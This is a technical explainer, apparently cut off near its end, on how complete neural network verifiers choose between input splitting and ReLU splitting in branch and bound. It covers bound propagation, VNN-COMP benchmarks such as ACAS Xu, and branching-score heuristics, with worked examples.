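# How competition neural network verifiers choose between input splitting and ReLU splitting

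## What are input splitting and ReLU splitting?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required for every input in a given region. Testing can't check every input, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many. A complete verifier always reaches a definite yes or no, given enough time, and many do so by splitting a hard problem into easier ones. Input splitting divides the range of one input, usually in half. ReLU splitting picks one neuron inside the network and treats the case where it is on separately from the case where it is off.

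### The verification problem

A neural network is a function f built from layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the values it receives and then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A verification problem consists of a network, a box that sets a minimum and maximum for each input, and a property of the form f(x) > 0 for every x in the box.

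*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reduces a wide range of requirements to this form by adding layers at the end of the network. If the outputs y must satisfy c·y > b, the extra layer computes c·y − b. If several requirements must hold together, it takes the minimum of their margins. If at least one must hold, it takes the maximum. For example, an image classifier is robust if the correct label's score minus each other label's score stays positive however the pixels change within the box. The property holds if the smallest value of f over the box is positive. Otherwise, the input that gives this value is a counterexample.

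Finding that smallest value is hard because of the ReLUs. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a single linear function, which is easy to check. But N ReLUs have up to 2^N combinations of states (*Learning to Split*, 2025). No verifier can enumerate them all for a network of useful size, and the general problem is NP-hard.

### Bounds from straight lines

Verifiers therefore begin with a cheap approximation, linear bound propagation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a ReLU's incoming value z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output is simply z, and if u ≤ 0 it is 0, so no approximation is necessary. The trouble comes from unstable ReLUs, those with l < 0 < u. For these the upper line runs through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope α:

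αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

CROWN, the propagation method behind many current tools, sets the slope α to 1 if u > −l and to 0 otherwise. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a version in which a tie gives 1, which is just as valid. CROWN's rule minimizes the area between the two lines, which is ½(u − l)[(1 − α)u − αl]. This area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1, and comparing u with −l shows which. A later variant, α-CROWN, starts from these slopes and adjusts them by gradient steps to improve the final bound.

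*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the lines combine. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU in the expression for f with the lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive, and with the upper line if it is negative. It then substitutes the weighted sums of the layer before, and repeats until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function that lies below f everywhere in the box. Its minimum is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller. The verifier also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and can get them by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output.

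If the minimum is above zero, the property is proved. If it is not, the verifier has learned nothing definite, because the linear function may lie well below f. A small example shows this. Let two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], write z = x₁ − x₂, and let

f = ReLU(z) − z/2 + 0.3.

This equals |z|/2 + 0.3, so f never falls below 0.3 and the property holds. The ReLU's input ranges over [−2, 2], so the slope rule has a tie between α = 0 and α = 1. The lower bound is −z/2 + 0.3 with α = 0 and z/2 + 0.3 with α = 1. Both fall to −0.7, at z = 2 and z = −2 respectively, so the pass fails with either slope.

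In this small case, α-CROWN would find the slope ½ and finish the proof without splitting. Adjusting slopes is less effective in larger networks. The upper line has no free slope to adjust, and at z = 0 it sits −ul/(u − l) above the true ReLU. LeCates and Wu explain that loose approximations in early layers also widen the ranges that later layers start from, so the error compounds through the network.

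### The branch-and-bound loop

When one pass is too loose, the verifier turns to branch and bound. It keeps a list of subproblems, each consisting of a box and a set of ReLUs whose state it has fixed. At the start the list holds one entry, the original box with no ReLU fixed. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list.
2. Compute a lower bound on f over it, usually by linear bound propagation.
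3. If the bound is above zero, discard the subproblem, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, search it for an actual input with f(x) ≤ 0. If one turns up, stop: the property is false.
5. If none does, split the subproblem into two pieces that together cover it, and put both on the list.

Once the list is empty, the property is proved. If time runs out first, the verifier returns "unknown". According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026, usually starts with a quick search for counterexamples, then runs a single bounding pass, and uses branch and bound only if neither step settles the question. Because bound propagation consists mostly of matrix arithmetic, a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of subproblems at once.

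Step 5 is where the two kinds of splitting part ways.

### What each split changes

An input cut shrinks the box. Every range inside the network depends on the box, so the verifier can recompute all of them, from the first layer to the last, and each may be narrower. Some unstable ReLUs become stable, and for the rest, the straight lines that bound them fit more closely.

In the example above, cutting x₁ at zero leaves z in [−1, 2] on one side and in [−2, 1] on the other, and the bound rises from −0.7 to −0.2 on both. Cutting x₂ at zero as well gives four boxes. In the two where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, the ReLU is stable and the bound is exact. In the other two the bound remains at −0.2, and one more cut of x₁ in each raises it to 0.05, which completes the proof with six boxes. The cuts made the error small enough for the proof even though four of the boxes still contain an unstable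 ReLU. The neuron switches on along the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, which no cut along a single input can follow.

A ReLU split divides the problem by the sign of z, the input to one ReLU, and leaves the input box unchanged. The verifier assumes z ≥ 0 in one piece and replaces the ReLU with z, and assumes z < 0 in the other and replaces it with 0. The neuron is then exactly linear in each piece, which may tighten the ranges of neurons in later layers. Bunel and colleagues note that the ranges in earlier layers may not tighten, whereas an input split makes it easy to tighten the ranges at every layer.

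In the example, the ReLU split alone does not improve the bound if the bounding method cannot use the constraint z ≥ 0. In the piece with z ≥ 0, f is exactly z/2 + 0.3, but a method that simply minimises this over the whole box still picks z = −2, which the split has ruled out, and returns −0.7 again. Earlier verifiers passed such constraints to a linear programming solver, which handles them properly but is slow and hard to run in parallel.

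*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, β-CROWN, that keeps the constraint inside bound propagation by giving each ReLU split its own multiplier β ≥ 0. In the piece where z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz from the expression being minimised. This can only lower the expression inside the piece, so the minimum over the box remains a valid lower bound on f in that piece. Where z is negative, it raises the expression and so penalises the values that the split excluded. In the example, the expression becomes z/2 + 0.3 − βz, and setting β = ½ cancels z and leaves 0.3. The other piece works the same way with the sign reversed, so the proof is complete with two subproblems. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the multipliers, together with the slopes α, by a few gradient steps and stop at any point.

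Tests by Wang and colleagues show how much this matters. They used three small image classifiers, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. On the classifier they call Base, β-CROWN took 226 seconds on average and timed out on 6% of the properties. A method that chose ReLUs by the same heuristic but computed its bounds by linear programming took 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36%. A third verifier, which ran CROWN on graphics processors and ignored the split constraints, took 695 seconds and timed out on 17%. The figures for the other two verifiers came from their own developers, so the runs were not matched in every respect, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to differences in set-up alone.

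The constraints also matter for completeness, because two ReLU splits can contradict each other and leave a subproblem that no input satisfies. Plain CROWN cannot detect that a subproblem is empty and may keep splitting it. β-CROWN can detect this because its lower bound then grows without limit as the multipliers increase. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with ReLU splits and β-CROWN is complete, because no approximation remains once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU. Input splits never create empty subproblems, since each half of a box still contains inputs.

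Which split is better depends on the network. The example has a single ReLU, which favours ReLU splitting, but input splitting may work better on a network with a handful of inputs and thousands of unstable ReLUs.

### Split type and the choice within it

Papers on verification often use "branching" both for choosing the split type, input or ReLU, and for then choosing which input to cut or which ReLU to fix. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying systems with neural network controllers, describes input splits and neuron splits as two families and uses "branching heuristic" only for the choice of dimension or neuron.

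A verifier's split type and its rule for choosing which input or ReLU to split can vary independently. Bunel and colleagues describe an early verifier, ReluVal, that splits inputs and uses gradients to choose which one. Its successor, Neurify, also uses gradients but splits ReLUs. Similarly, a verifier that splits only inputs can use different rules, such as cutting the longest side of the input box or the side to which the current bound is most sensitive.

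Much of the research literature concerns the second decision, especially branching scores, which are quickly computed estimates of how much a candidate split will tighten the bound. This report is about the first decision, whether to split inputs or ReLUs. Branching scores affect that decision mainly when a tool uses them to compare an input split directly with a ReLU split.

### VNN-COMP and ACAS Xu

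The main public test of these tools is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. In the first, friendly edition, teams ran their own tools and reported the results. From 2021, the organisers ran every tool themselves, on cloud machines of equal cost and with standard file formats (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*). The competition is made up of instances, each with one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 instances in all, and 13 tools. Each tool's developers supply its settings.

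A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100, and add up the results. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. In 2021 the fastest tools on each instance also received a small bonus, but the 2026 rules have none. A better choice of split now raises a tool's score only when it lets the tool solve an instance that would otherwise time out.

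The ACAS Xu benchmark is a convenient running example because its networks are small enough for both kinds of splitting to be plausible. It consists of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has 5 inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in 6 layers, so at each step a verifier can split one of the 5 inputs or fix one of up to 300 ReLUs. Each network also has 5 outputs, one per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest value. The benchmark checks four of its ten properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Its description is the same in the 2021 and 2026 reports.

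## Why does the number of inputs matter so much?

The usual advice is to split inputs when a network has few of them and ReLUs when it has many. The argument for it starts from how little one input cut achieves when there are many inputs. Take a neuron in the first layer that receives

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and let dᵢ be the width of the range of xᵢ. The range of z then has width W = |w₁|d₁ + … + |wₙ|dₙ, and halving the range of xᵢ takes |wᵢ|dᵢ/2 off it. If all n inputs contribute equally, W shrinks by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% for 5 inputs and 0.5% for 100. W matters because it limits the error of the straight-line bounds. The upper line is never more than W/4 above the true ReLU, and CROWN's lower line is never more than W/2 below it.

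To halve W, the verifier has to halve the range of every input, which splits the original box into 2ⁿ smaller ones, where n is the number of inputs. ACAS Xu has 5 inputs, so one round of halving produces 32 boxes. Four rounds produce 2²⁰, about a million, which is manageable for a graphics processor that bounds tens of thousands at once. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, a single round produces about 10²³⁶ boxes.

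A ReLU split removes one neuron's approximation error completely, however many inputs feed that neuron. But N ReLUs have 2^N combinations of states, or 2³⁰⁰ for ACAS Xu, so ReLU splitting is practical only when a proof needs to split a small share of them. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the method starts to fail on larger networks with many unstable ReLUs, where each split helps less. The time input splitting takes therefore depends on how many inputs need cutting, and the time ReLU splitting takes depends on how many neurons need splitting, though the usual advice is based only on the inputs.

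### Two inputs and two ReLUs

Two small examples show both sides of the argument. Both use CROWN's slope rule, with a tie giving α = 0. In example A, x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁.

The task is to prove y > −0.5. This holds because y is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it is never below 0.

Both ReLUs receive values in [−2, 2]. The rule sets both slopes to 0, which leaves −x₁ as the lower bound. This bound falls to −1 at x₁ = 1, so the first pass fails.

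Suppose the verifier instead splits the input x₁ at zero. In the half with x₁ ≥ 0, both ReLUs receive values in [−1, 2], so both slopes become 1. The lower bound is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − x₁ = x₁, which is at least 0. In the other half, both ranges are [−2, 1], both slopes stay at 0, and the bound is −x₁, which is also at least 0, so two pieces complete the proof. Splitting x₂ works equally well, because the bound is x₂ on one side and −x₂ on the other. A single input split shifts the ranges of both ReLUs so that they are no longer centred on zero, and the slope rule can then pick the better line for each.

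ReLU splitting takes longer. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. In the piece where this sum is non-negative, the lower bound is (x₁ + x₂) + 0 − x₁ = x₂. The point x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 still satisfies the constraint, so the bound remains at −1. The bound is no better in the negative piece, which contains points arbitrarily close to that one. The verifier has to split the second ReLU in both pieces, which makes four pieces in total.

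Even after splitting both ReLUs, ReLU splitting must use the split constraints. Where both ReLUs are on, y equals x₁, and minimising that over the whole box gives −1 again. The constraints x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 together imply x₁ ≥ 0, which β-CROWN recovers by setting both multipliers to ½. The other three pieces follow by symmetry. Input splitting needs three bounding passes, counting the one that failed, and ReLU splitting needs seven.

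The difference disappears with optimised slopes. Setting α = ½ for both ReLUs gives ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ = 0, so the verifier proves the property on the first pass, without splitting. Better bounding makes the choice of split matter less, so the results of an experiment comparing the two kinds of split hold only for the bounding method it used.

### A hundred inputs and one ReLU

In example B, s is the mean of 100 inputs, each in [−1, 1], and

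y = ReLU(s) − s/2.

The task is to prove y > −0.1, which is true because y = |s|/2 is never negative. The range of s is [−1, 1], and the rule sets the slope to 0. This gives a lower bound of −s/2, which falls to −0.5 at s = 1 and is therefore too low to prove the property.

One ReLU split is enough, so the proof has two pieces. Where s ≥ 0, y is s/2, and a multiplier of ½ brings the bound to 0. The negative piece works the same way.

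Input splitting is hopeless here. Halving one input moves one end of the range of s by only 0.01. Take a piece in which the verifier has kept the upper half of p inputs and the lower half of q others, and has left the rest whole. Then s runs from −(100 − p)/100 to (100 − q)/100. There are two cases:

- If p > q, the slope is 1 and the bound is −(100 − p)/200. This is above −0.1 only if p > 80.
- If p ≤ q, the slope is 0 and the bound is −(100 − q)/200. This is above −0.1 only if q > 80.

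The verifier therefore needs at least 81 cuts, all in the same direction, before it can discard a piece. Each cut halves the volume, so such a piece covers at most 2⁻⁸¹ of the original box, and the proof needs at least 2⁸¹ pieces, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. At a million pieces a second, that would take about 77 billion years. Halving the same input repeatedly does not reduce the number of pieces, because the second cut moves the end of its range only half as far as the first.

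Optimised slopes solve this example too, again with α = ½, but they fail on a slightly different one. Let y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), where two separate neurons compute the two terms. Then y is always 0, and the property to prove is again y > −0.1. The bound uses the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second, so even the best slope gives a lower bound of only −0.5. ReLU splitting finishes with four pieces. Input splitting needs at least 89 cuts before it can discard any piece, and so at least 2⁸⁹ pieces. ReLU splitting can therefore need far fewer pieces than input splitting even when the slopes are optimised.

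The number 100 is slightly misleading, though, because the output depends on the inputs only through s. A single cut at s = 0 would settle example B. The ReLU split makes that cut, but input splitting cannot because it works on one input at a time.

### The experiments behind the advice

Most of the experimental evidence on trained networks comes from Bunel and colleagues, who published a preliminary version of their study in 2018. For the 2020 article, they added convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and a new way of choosing which ReLUs to split. They compared five of their own branch-and-bound methods, all of which compute the final output bound by linear programming.

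| Method | Splits | How it chooses | Ranges of hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | inputs | longest side of the box | linear programming |
| BaBSB | inputs | largest estimated gain in the bound | linear programming |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one | linear programming |
| BaBSR | ReLUs | largest estimated gain in the bound | fast, looser formulas |
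| BaBSRL | ReLUs | largest estimated gain in the bound | linear programming for one layer, fast formulas for the rest |

BaB and reluBaB make the cleanest comparison because they differ in little besides whether they split inputs or ReLUs. Both bound subproblems in the same way and use crude rules to choose each split. They were tested on two sets of small networks, with a limit of two hours per property on one processor core.

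On ACAS Xu, with 5 inputs and 188 properties, the difference between BaB and reluBaB was small. How the method chose which input to split mattered more. BaBSB, which differs from BaB only in that choice, solved 185 of the properties (98.4%) within an hour. Reluplex, an older solver that splits ReLUs, solved 79.3% in two hours. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. BaBSB, BaB and reluBaB took similar times per subproblem, at 1.81, 2.11 and 1.69 seconds respectively.

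The other set, CollisionDetection, has 500 properties of a small network with 6 inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Most methods finished them all in about ten seconds, but reluBaB was much slower than the rest. So the matched pair favours input splitting on one set and shows little difference on the other. Bunel and colleagues did not run BaBSR on either set, because they judged its loose ranges unsuitable for small networks, so these results don't compare the best input splitter with the best ReLU splitter.

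The evidence for ReLU splitting comes from two convolutional networks that classify MNIST images. Both have 784 inputs; one has 4,804 ReLUs and the other has 1,226. The first tests compared every method on easy properties, meaning those that a solver based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) could settle within 100 seconds. MILP represents each unstable ReLU with a 0-or-1 variable and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. BaBSR did better than the MILP solver on these properties, and BaBSB did significantly worse.

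Later authors cite this result, but it does not isolate the effect of the split type, because BaBSR and BaBSB also differ in how they compute the ranges of hidden neurons and in the formula they use to estimate gains. At 784 inputs, BaBSB, an input splitter, solved some of the easy properties, while four of the five ReLU splitters in the test, including reluBaB and Reluplex, solved none. Bunel and colleagues attribute reluBaB's failure to the amount of computation its bounds require, and BaBSR's success largely to its choice of ReLUs.

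Only BaBSR, the MILP solver and a third tool, ERAN, were then tested on the full sets of 1,000 and 1,200 properties, with an hour for each. BaBSR did best on the larger network. On the smaller network, it did best on easy properties, but the MILP solver did slightly better on the hardest. There is no result for input splitting at the full time limit.

In one experiment, Bunel and colleagues varied the number of inputs but kept the rest of the architecture fixed at 4 layers of 25 hidden units. They trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the first 5, 10, 25, 100, 500 or 784 principal components of each image (the directions in which the images vary most). They report that more inputs made the problem harder and that the trend was similar for almost all methods. The usual advice alone would imply that ReLU splitters cope much better than input splitters as the inputs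 increase. The evidence is weak because there was only one network for each input size, and Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from the set.

Another of their tests contradicts the advice. Each TwinStream network runs two identical copies of a random network on the same inputs and subtracts one output from the other, much like the variant of example B with two identical neurons. It then adds a constant that makes the result positive, so every property holds. These networks have only 5, 10 or 25 inputs, yet BaB and BaBSB performed worst of all the methods on the 81 problems. The MILP solver did best, and BaBSRL did better than BaBSR and reluBaB. The paper concludes that ReLU splitting is preferable when neurons in the same layer are highly correlated, even in a small network. The weights are random, so the networks may not resemble any in practical use, but the results show that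 input splitting can perform poorly even when there are few inputs.

### From experiments to a general rule

Bunel and colleagues recommend input splitting for small problems with few inputs and their scored ReLU splitting for large convolutional networks. One of their two reasons for the second recommendation is that BaBSB tests a cut of every input before choosing each split, so choosing takes longer as the number of inputs grows. This drawback is specific to BaBSB's rule, since input splitting can instead cut the longest side of the box, which takes little computation to find.

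The other reason is that inputs are only a small share of the possible splits in a large network, so a method that ignores ReLUs gives up most of its options. This does not fit the numbers well. Inputs are 5 of the 305 candidates (1.6%) on ACAS Xu, compared with 14% and 39% on the two MNIST networks, so ReLU splitting should have had its greatest advantage on ACAS Xu.

Later papers state the finding more broadly, and not always with the same condition. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), Lu and Kumar, who also co-wrote the 2020 article, write that ReLU splitting is more effective for large-scale networks. Their condition is the size of the network, not the number of inputs. Ferrari and colleagues call input splitting inefficient in high-dimensional input spaces and ReLU splitting "far more efficient", and their own verifier splits only ReLUs. *Efficient Neural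 Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives the counting argument, that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and adds that ReLU splitting performs and scales better. All three papers cite Bunel and colleagues for the advantage of ReLU splitting.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, followed the rule in their experiments, using input splitting for ACAS Xu and ReLU splitting for MNIST and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. That is reasonable for studying how to reuse a proof after a network changes, but it cannot show whether the opposite assignment would have been worse. They also note a difference unrelated to dimension. Input splitting works with any activation function, while splitting on neurons gives a complete verifier only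 if the activation is piecewise linear, as ReLU is.

The rule may well be right for most image classifiers. The counting argument supports it better than the experiments do, but that argument holds only if many inputs matter and the verifier would have to split most of them.

### Which inputs count?

A rule based on the number of inputs should count only those that the property allows to vary, a number called the effective input dimension. A property may fix most of a network's inputs, and a fixed input has a range of width zero, so it cannot be split.

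Ladner and colleagues, the organisers of VNN-COMP 2026, include a column with this name in their overview of the benchmarks. These are some of its entries:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Effective input dimension, as listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| cGAN | image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
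| safeNLP | sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| NN4Sys | database and video-streaming components | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 |
| Collins RUL CNN | remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| CIFAR100 | image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

The number of inputs is a poor guide to a network's size. The largest TLL network has 67 million parameters and 2 inputs, while safeNLP has 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. On TLL Verify Bench, choosing by network size would therefore lead to ReLU splitting, while choosing by number of inputs would lead to input splitting. The cGAN networks take 5 inputs (a distance and 4 values that control the surroundings) and generate an image of up to 64 by 64 pixels, which a second part of the same network then examines. A verifier can split these 5 inputs,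 even though much of the computation resembles that of an image classifier.

The listed input counts do not always match the number of inputs that the properties vary. For Collins RUL, the table gives 400 to 800 inputs, but the benchmark's robustness properties change only 2 to 16 at a time. A verifier would treat these problems as high-dimensional if it used the table's figure or counted all the network's inputs, but as close to ACAS Xu in size if it counted only the inputs whose range has non-zero width.

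The number of inputs that can change can vary even within a benchmark. VGGNet16's 18 instances all use the same network, but their properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. According to the counting argument, input splitting would be the better choice for the single-pixel property and impractical for the one that changes every value. A verifier that picks one split type for the whole benchmark will therefore use a poorly suited one on some instances.

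The table also seems to contain plain errors. The row for Yolo, an object-detection benchmark, repeats NN4Sys's range of 1 to 308. It also gives a range of 22,000 to 37 million parameters, although the organisers' statistics list only one network for that benchmark. Anyone using the column to test whether input dimension predicts the better split should check it against the property files.

Even a correct count would treat all varying inputs alike. Each input contributes to W in proportion to |wᵢ|dᵢ, and these contributions can be very uneven. If 10 of 784 inputs accounted for 90% of W, halving the ranges of those 10 would reduce W by 45% and create 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boxes. If all 784 contributed equally, halving the same 10 ranges would reduce W by about 0.6%, although the effective input dimension is 784 in both cases.

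## How do verifiers estimate what a split will gain?

The most reliable way to choose a split is to try every input and every unstable ReLU, compute a lower bound on f in both pieces, and keep the split that leaves the best bounds. Researchers in integer programming call this full strong branching. On ACAS Xu, it could mean computing 610 bounds before every split, two for each of 305 candidates. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as impractical for the large search spaces of neural network verification. Tools therefore use branching scores, which avoid most of this computation.

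Most scores cover only inputs or only ReLUs, and the two kinds are in different units. To choose the split type by score, a verifier would need one scale for both.

### Scores for inputs

The simplest rule, longest edge, cuts the input with the largest width dᵢ. It ignores the network and depends on the units. One ACAS Xu property lets the distance between the aircraft vary from 250 to 400 and an angle from 0.2 to 0.4 radians. In these raw units, the rule would cut the distance ten times before cutting the angle, so it makes sense only if the inputs are on comparable scales.

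ReluVal's rule takes the network into account through the gradient. It computes an upper bound Uᵢ on the size of ∂f/∂xᵢ anywhere in the box, and cuts the input with the largest smear value,

sᵢ = Uᵢdᵢ.

The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, in which each ReLU contributes a factor of 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. To compute the bound Uᵢ, the verifier works back from the output, assuming whichever ReLU states make the gradient largest. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) points out that this bound can be very loose, and that the network may reach it only in a tiny part of the box. The paper also argues that the gradient is the wrong thing to measure, because the error in the output bounds comes from the straight lines used to bound unstable ReLUs. For a purely linear function, the output bound is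 exact however large the gradient is.

BaBSB, the "smart branching" rule from Bunel and colleagues, comes much closer to strong branching. It cuts each input in turn and estimates a lower bound for both pieces with a fast formula due to Wong and Kolter. The score is the lower of the two bounds:

score(i) = min(bound of lower half, bound of upper half).

The verifier splits the input with the highest score. Once the neuron ranges are known, each estimate takes one backward pass through the network. There are two estimates per input, so n inputs need 2n passes.

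Many implementations use a simpler form. As *Closing the Loop* explains, they typically take the estimate from the coefficients of the bound they already have. If the current bound is f ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c, the score is

score(i) = |aᵢ|dᵢ.

The simple score takes almost no computation, but it no longer measures what BaBSB measures. A linear function reaches its minimum at a corner of the box, and halving the range of input i leaves that corner in one of the two pieces. If the lines around the ReLUs stay as they were, the bound in that piece does not change, while the bound in the other rises by |aᵢ|dᵢ/2. The simple score is therefore twice the gain in the better piece. Any improvement in the worse piece has to come from tighter lines, which the simple score ignores.

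Example A from the previous section shows the effect. It has

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁,

with both inputs in [−1, 1], and CROWN's first lower bound is −x₁. The coefficients are −1 and 0 and both widths are 2, so x₁ scores 2 and x₂ scores 0. Yet cutting x₂ at zero proves y ≥ 0 just as cutting x₁ does, because either cut lets the slope rule pick better lines. The full BaBSB calculation, with CROWN's slopes recomputed in each piece, gives both inputs a score of 0, up from a bound of −1, and so correctly rates them as equal.

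The mistake does no harm here, because x₁ is as good a choice as any. It slows the proof when there is a third input x₃, also in [−1, 1], that only adds 3x₃ to the output. Suppose the property to prove is y > −3.5, which holds because y is never below −3. The first lower bound is −x₁ + 3x₃, which has a minimum of −4. Cutting x₁ or x₂ raises that minimum to −3 in both halves and finishes the proof in three bounding passes. The simple score ranks x₃ highest, even though x₃ causes no relaxation error. A verifier that follows this score cuts x₃ twice before it cuts x₁, and needs seven passes.

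Rubies-Royo and colleagues designed their score to avoid this kind of mistake. It estimates how a cut would change the range [l, u] of every hidden neuron. Their verifier finds these ranges by linear programming, and the solver also returns a shadow price for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint moves. Halving an input moves one side of the box by a known amount. Multiplying that amount by the rates, which the method carries forward from layer to layer, gives estimated new ranges for all neurons without solving any further programs. The score is

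L(i) = −Σ max(0, u)·min(0, l),

with the sum over all hidden neurons and their estimated ranges after a cut of input i. The verifier cuts the input with the smallest L. A stable neuron adds nothing to the sum. An unstable one adds u|l|, which is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line, so L is zero only when every relaxation is exact.

The scores for the three-input example are:

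| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Preferred input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest edge, dᵢ | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Smear, Uᵢdᵢ | 2 | 2 | 6 | x₃ |
| Simple BaBSB, \|aᵢ\|dᵢ | 2 | 0 | 6 | x₃ |
| Shadow prices, L (lower is better) | 4 | 4 | 8 | x₁ or x₂ |
| Actual bound in the worse half | −3 | −3 | −4 | x₁ or x₂ |

Shadow prices have a mostly modest advantage over the smear rule on ACAS Xu. Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared the two in the same verifier, with three hours per network. On property 1, shadow prices reduced the number of subproblems from 5,241 to 4,541 and the time by 13%. The improvement was largest on property 3, where the number of subproblems fell from 464 to 164 and the time by 64%. On property 8, the number of subproblems rose from 95 to 245, although that property covers only one network. Over the whole set, the verifier timed out six times with the smear rule and three times with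 shadow prices.

L also has a weakness, because it counts every neuron equally, even those that don't matter to the output. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) makes the same criticism of gradients and widths, that neither estimates the error an input causes. Its score for an input is a sum over the unstable neurons, where each term is based on the width of the input's range and the size of the input's coefficients in that neuron's linear bounds. An input like x₃, which feeds no unstable neuron, scores zero.

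### Scores for ReLUs

A network can have thousands of unstable ReLUs, so two backward passes for each would take too long. BaBSR, from Bunel and colleagues, scores all of them in a single pass. Let c be the ReLU's coefficient in the expression for f when the backward pass reaches it, b the neuron's bias, and r = u/(u − l) the slope of its upper line. The score is

score = | min(−rcb, (1 − r)cb) + r|l|·max(0, −c) |.

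BaBSR gives the lower line the same slope r as the upper line, so the bias contributes rcb to the bound before the split. If the ReLU is off, that contribution disappears and the bound changes by −rcb. If it is on, the contribution becomes cb, a change of (1 − r)cb. The formula uses the worse of the two changes. The last term applies only when c is negative, because the bound then uses the upper line, which is r|l| above the true ReLU at zero, and splitting removes that gap in both pieces.

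The formula leaves out everything the split changes further back in the network. Bunel and colleagues justify this by observing that the terms they keep usually dominate when the weights in each layer are of similar size. The formula takes an absolute value, so an estimated drop in the bound counts as much as an equal rise. When all the scores are close to zero, they give little guidance, so BaBSR uses another rule, such as a random choice.

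Example A is one of these cases. Both ReLUs have c = 1 and b = 0, so both score 0. These scores are accurate for each split by itself, since neither improves the bound alone, but they don't show that splitting both would finish the proof. In the variant of example B, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), the first neuron scores 0 and the second scores ½, because only the second uses its upper line.

De Palma and colleagues' filtered smart branching (FSB) uses quick-to-compute scores to shortlist ReLUs, then applies strong branching to the shortlist. From each layer it takes the ReLU with the highest score on a modified BaBSR formula, meant to favour splits that help both pieces, and the one with the largest r|l|·max(0, −c). It then computes lower bounds for both pieces of each candidate, using the better of CROWN and the Wong–Kolter formula, and picks the ReLU whose worse piece has the highest bound. On ACAS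 Xu networks, which have six layers of ReLUs, the shortlist has at most 12 candidates and needs at most 24 bounds, compared with up to 600 for strong branching on all the ReLUs.

GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method for networks with activations other than ReLU, takes a different shortcut. Shi, Jin and colleagues, in *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, found that the terms BaBSR discards are important for these networks. During the initial bounding pass, their method stores linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs:

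A̲x + c̲ ≤ z ≤ A̅x + c̅.

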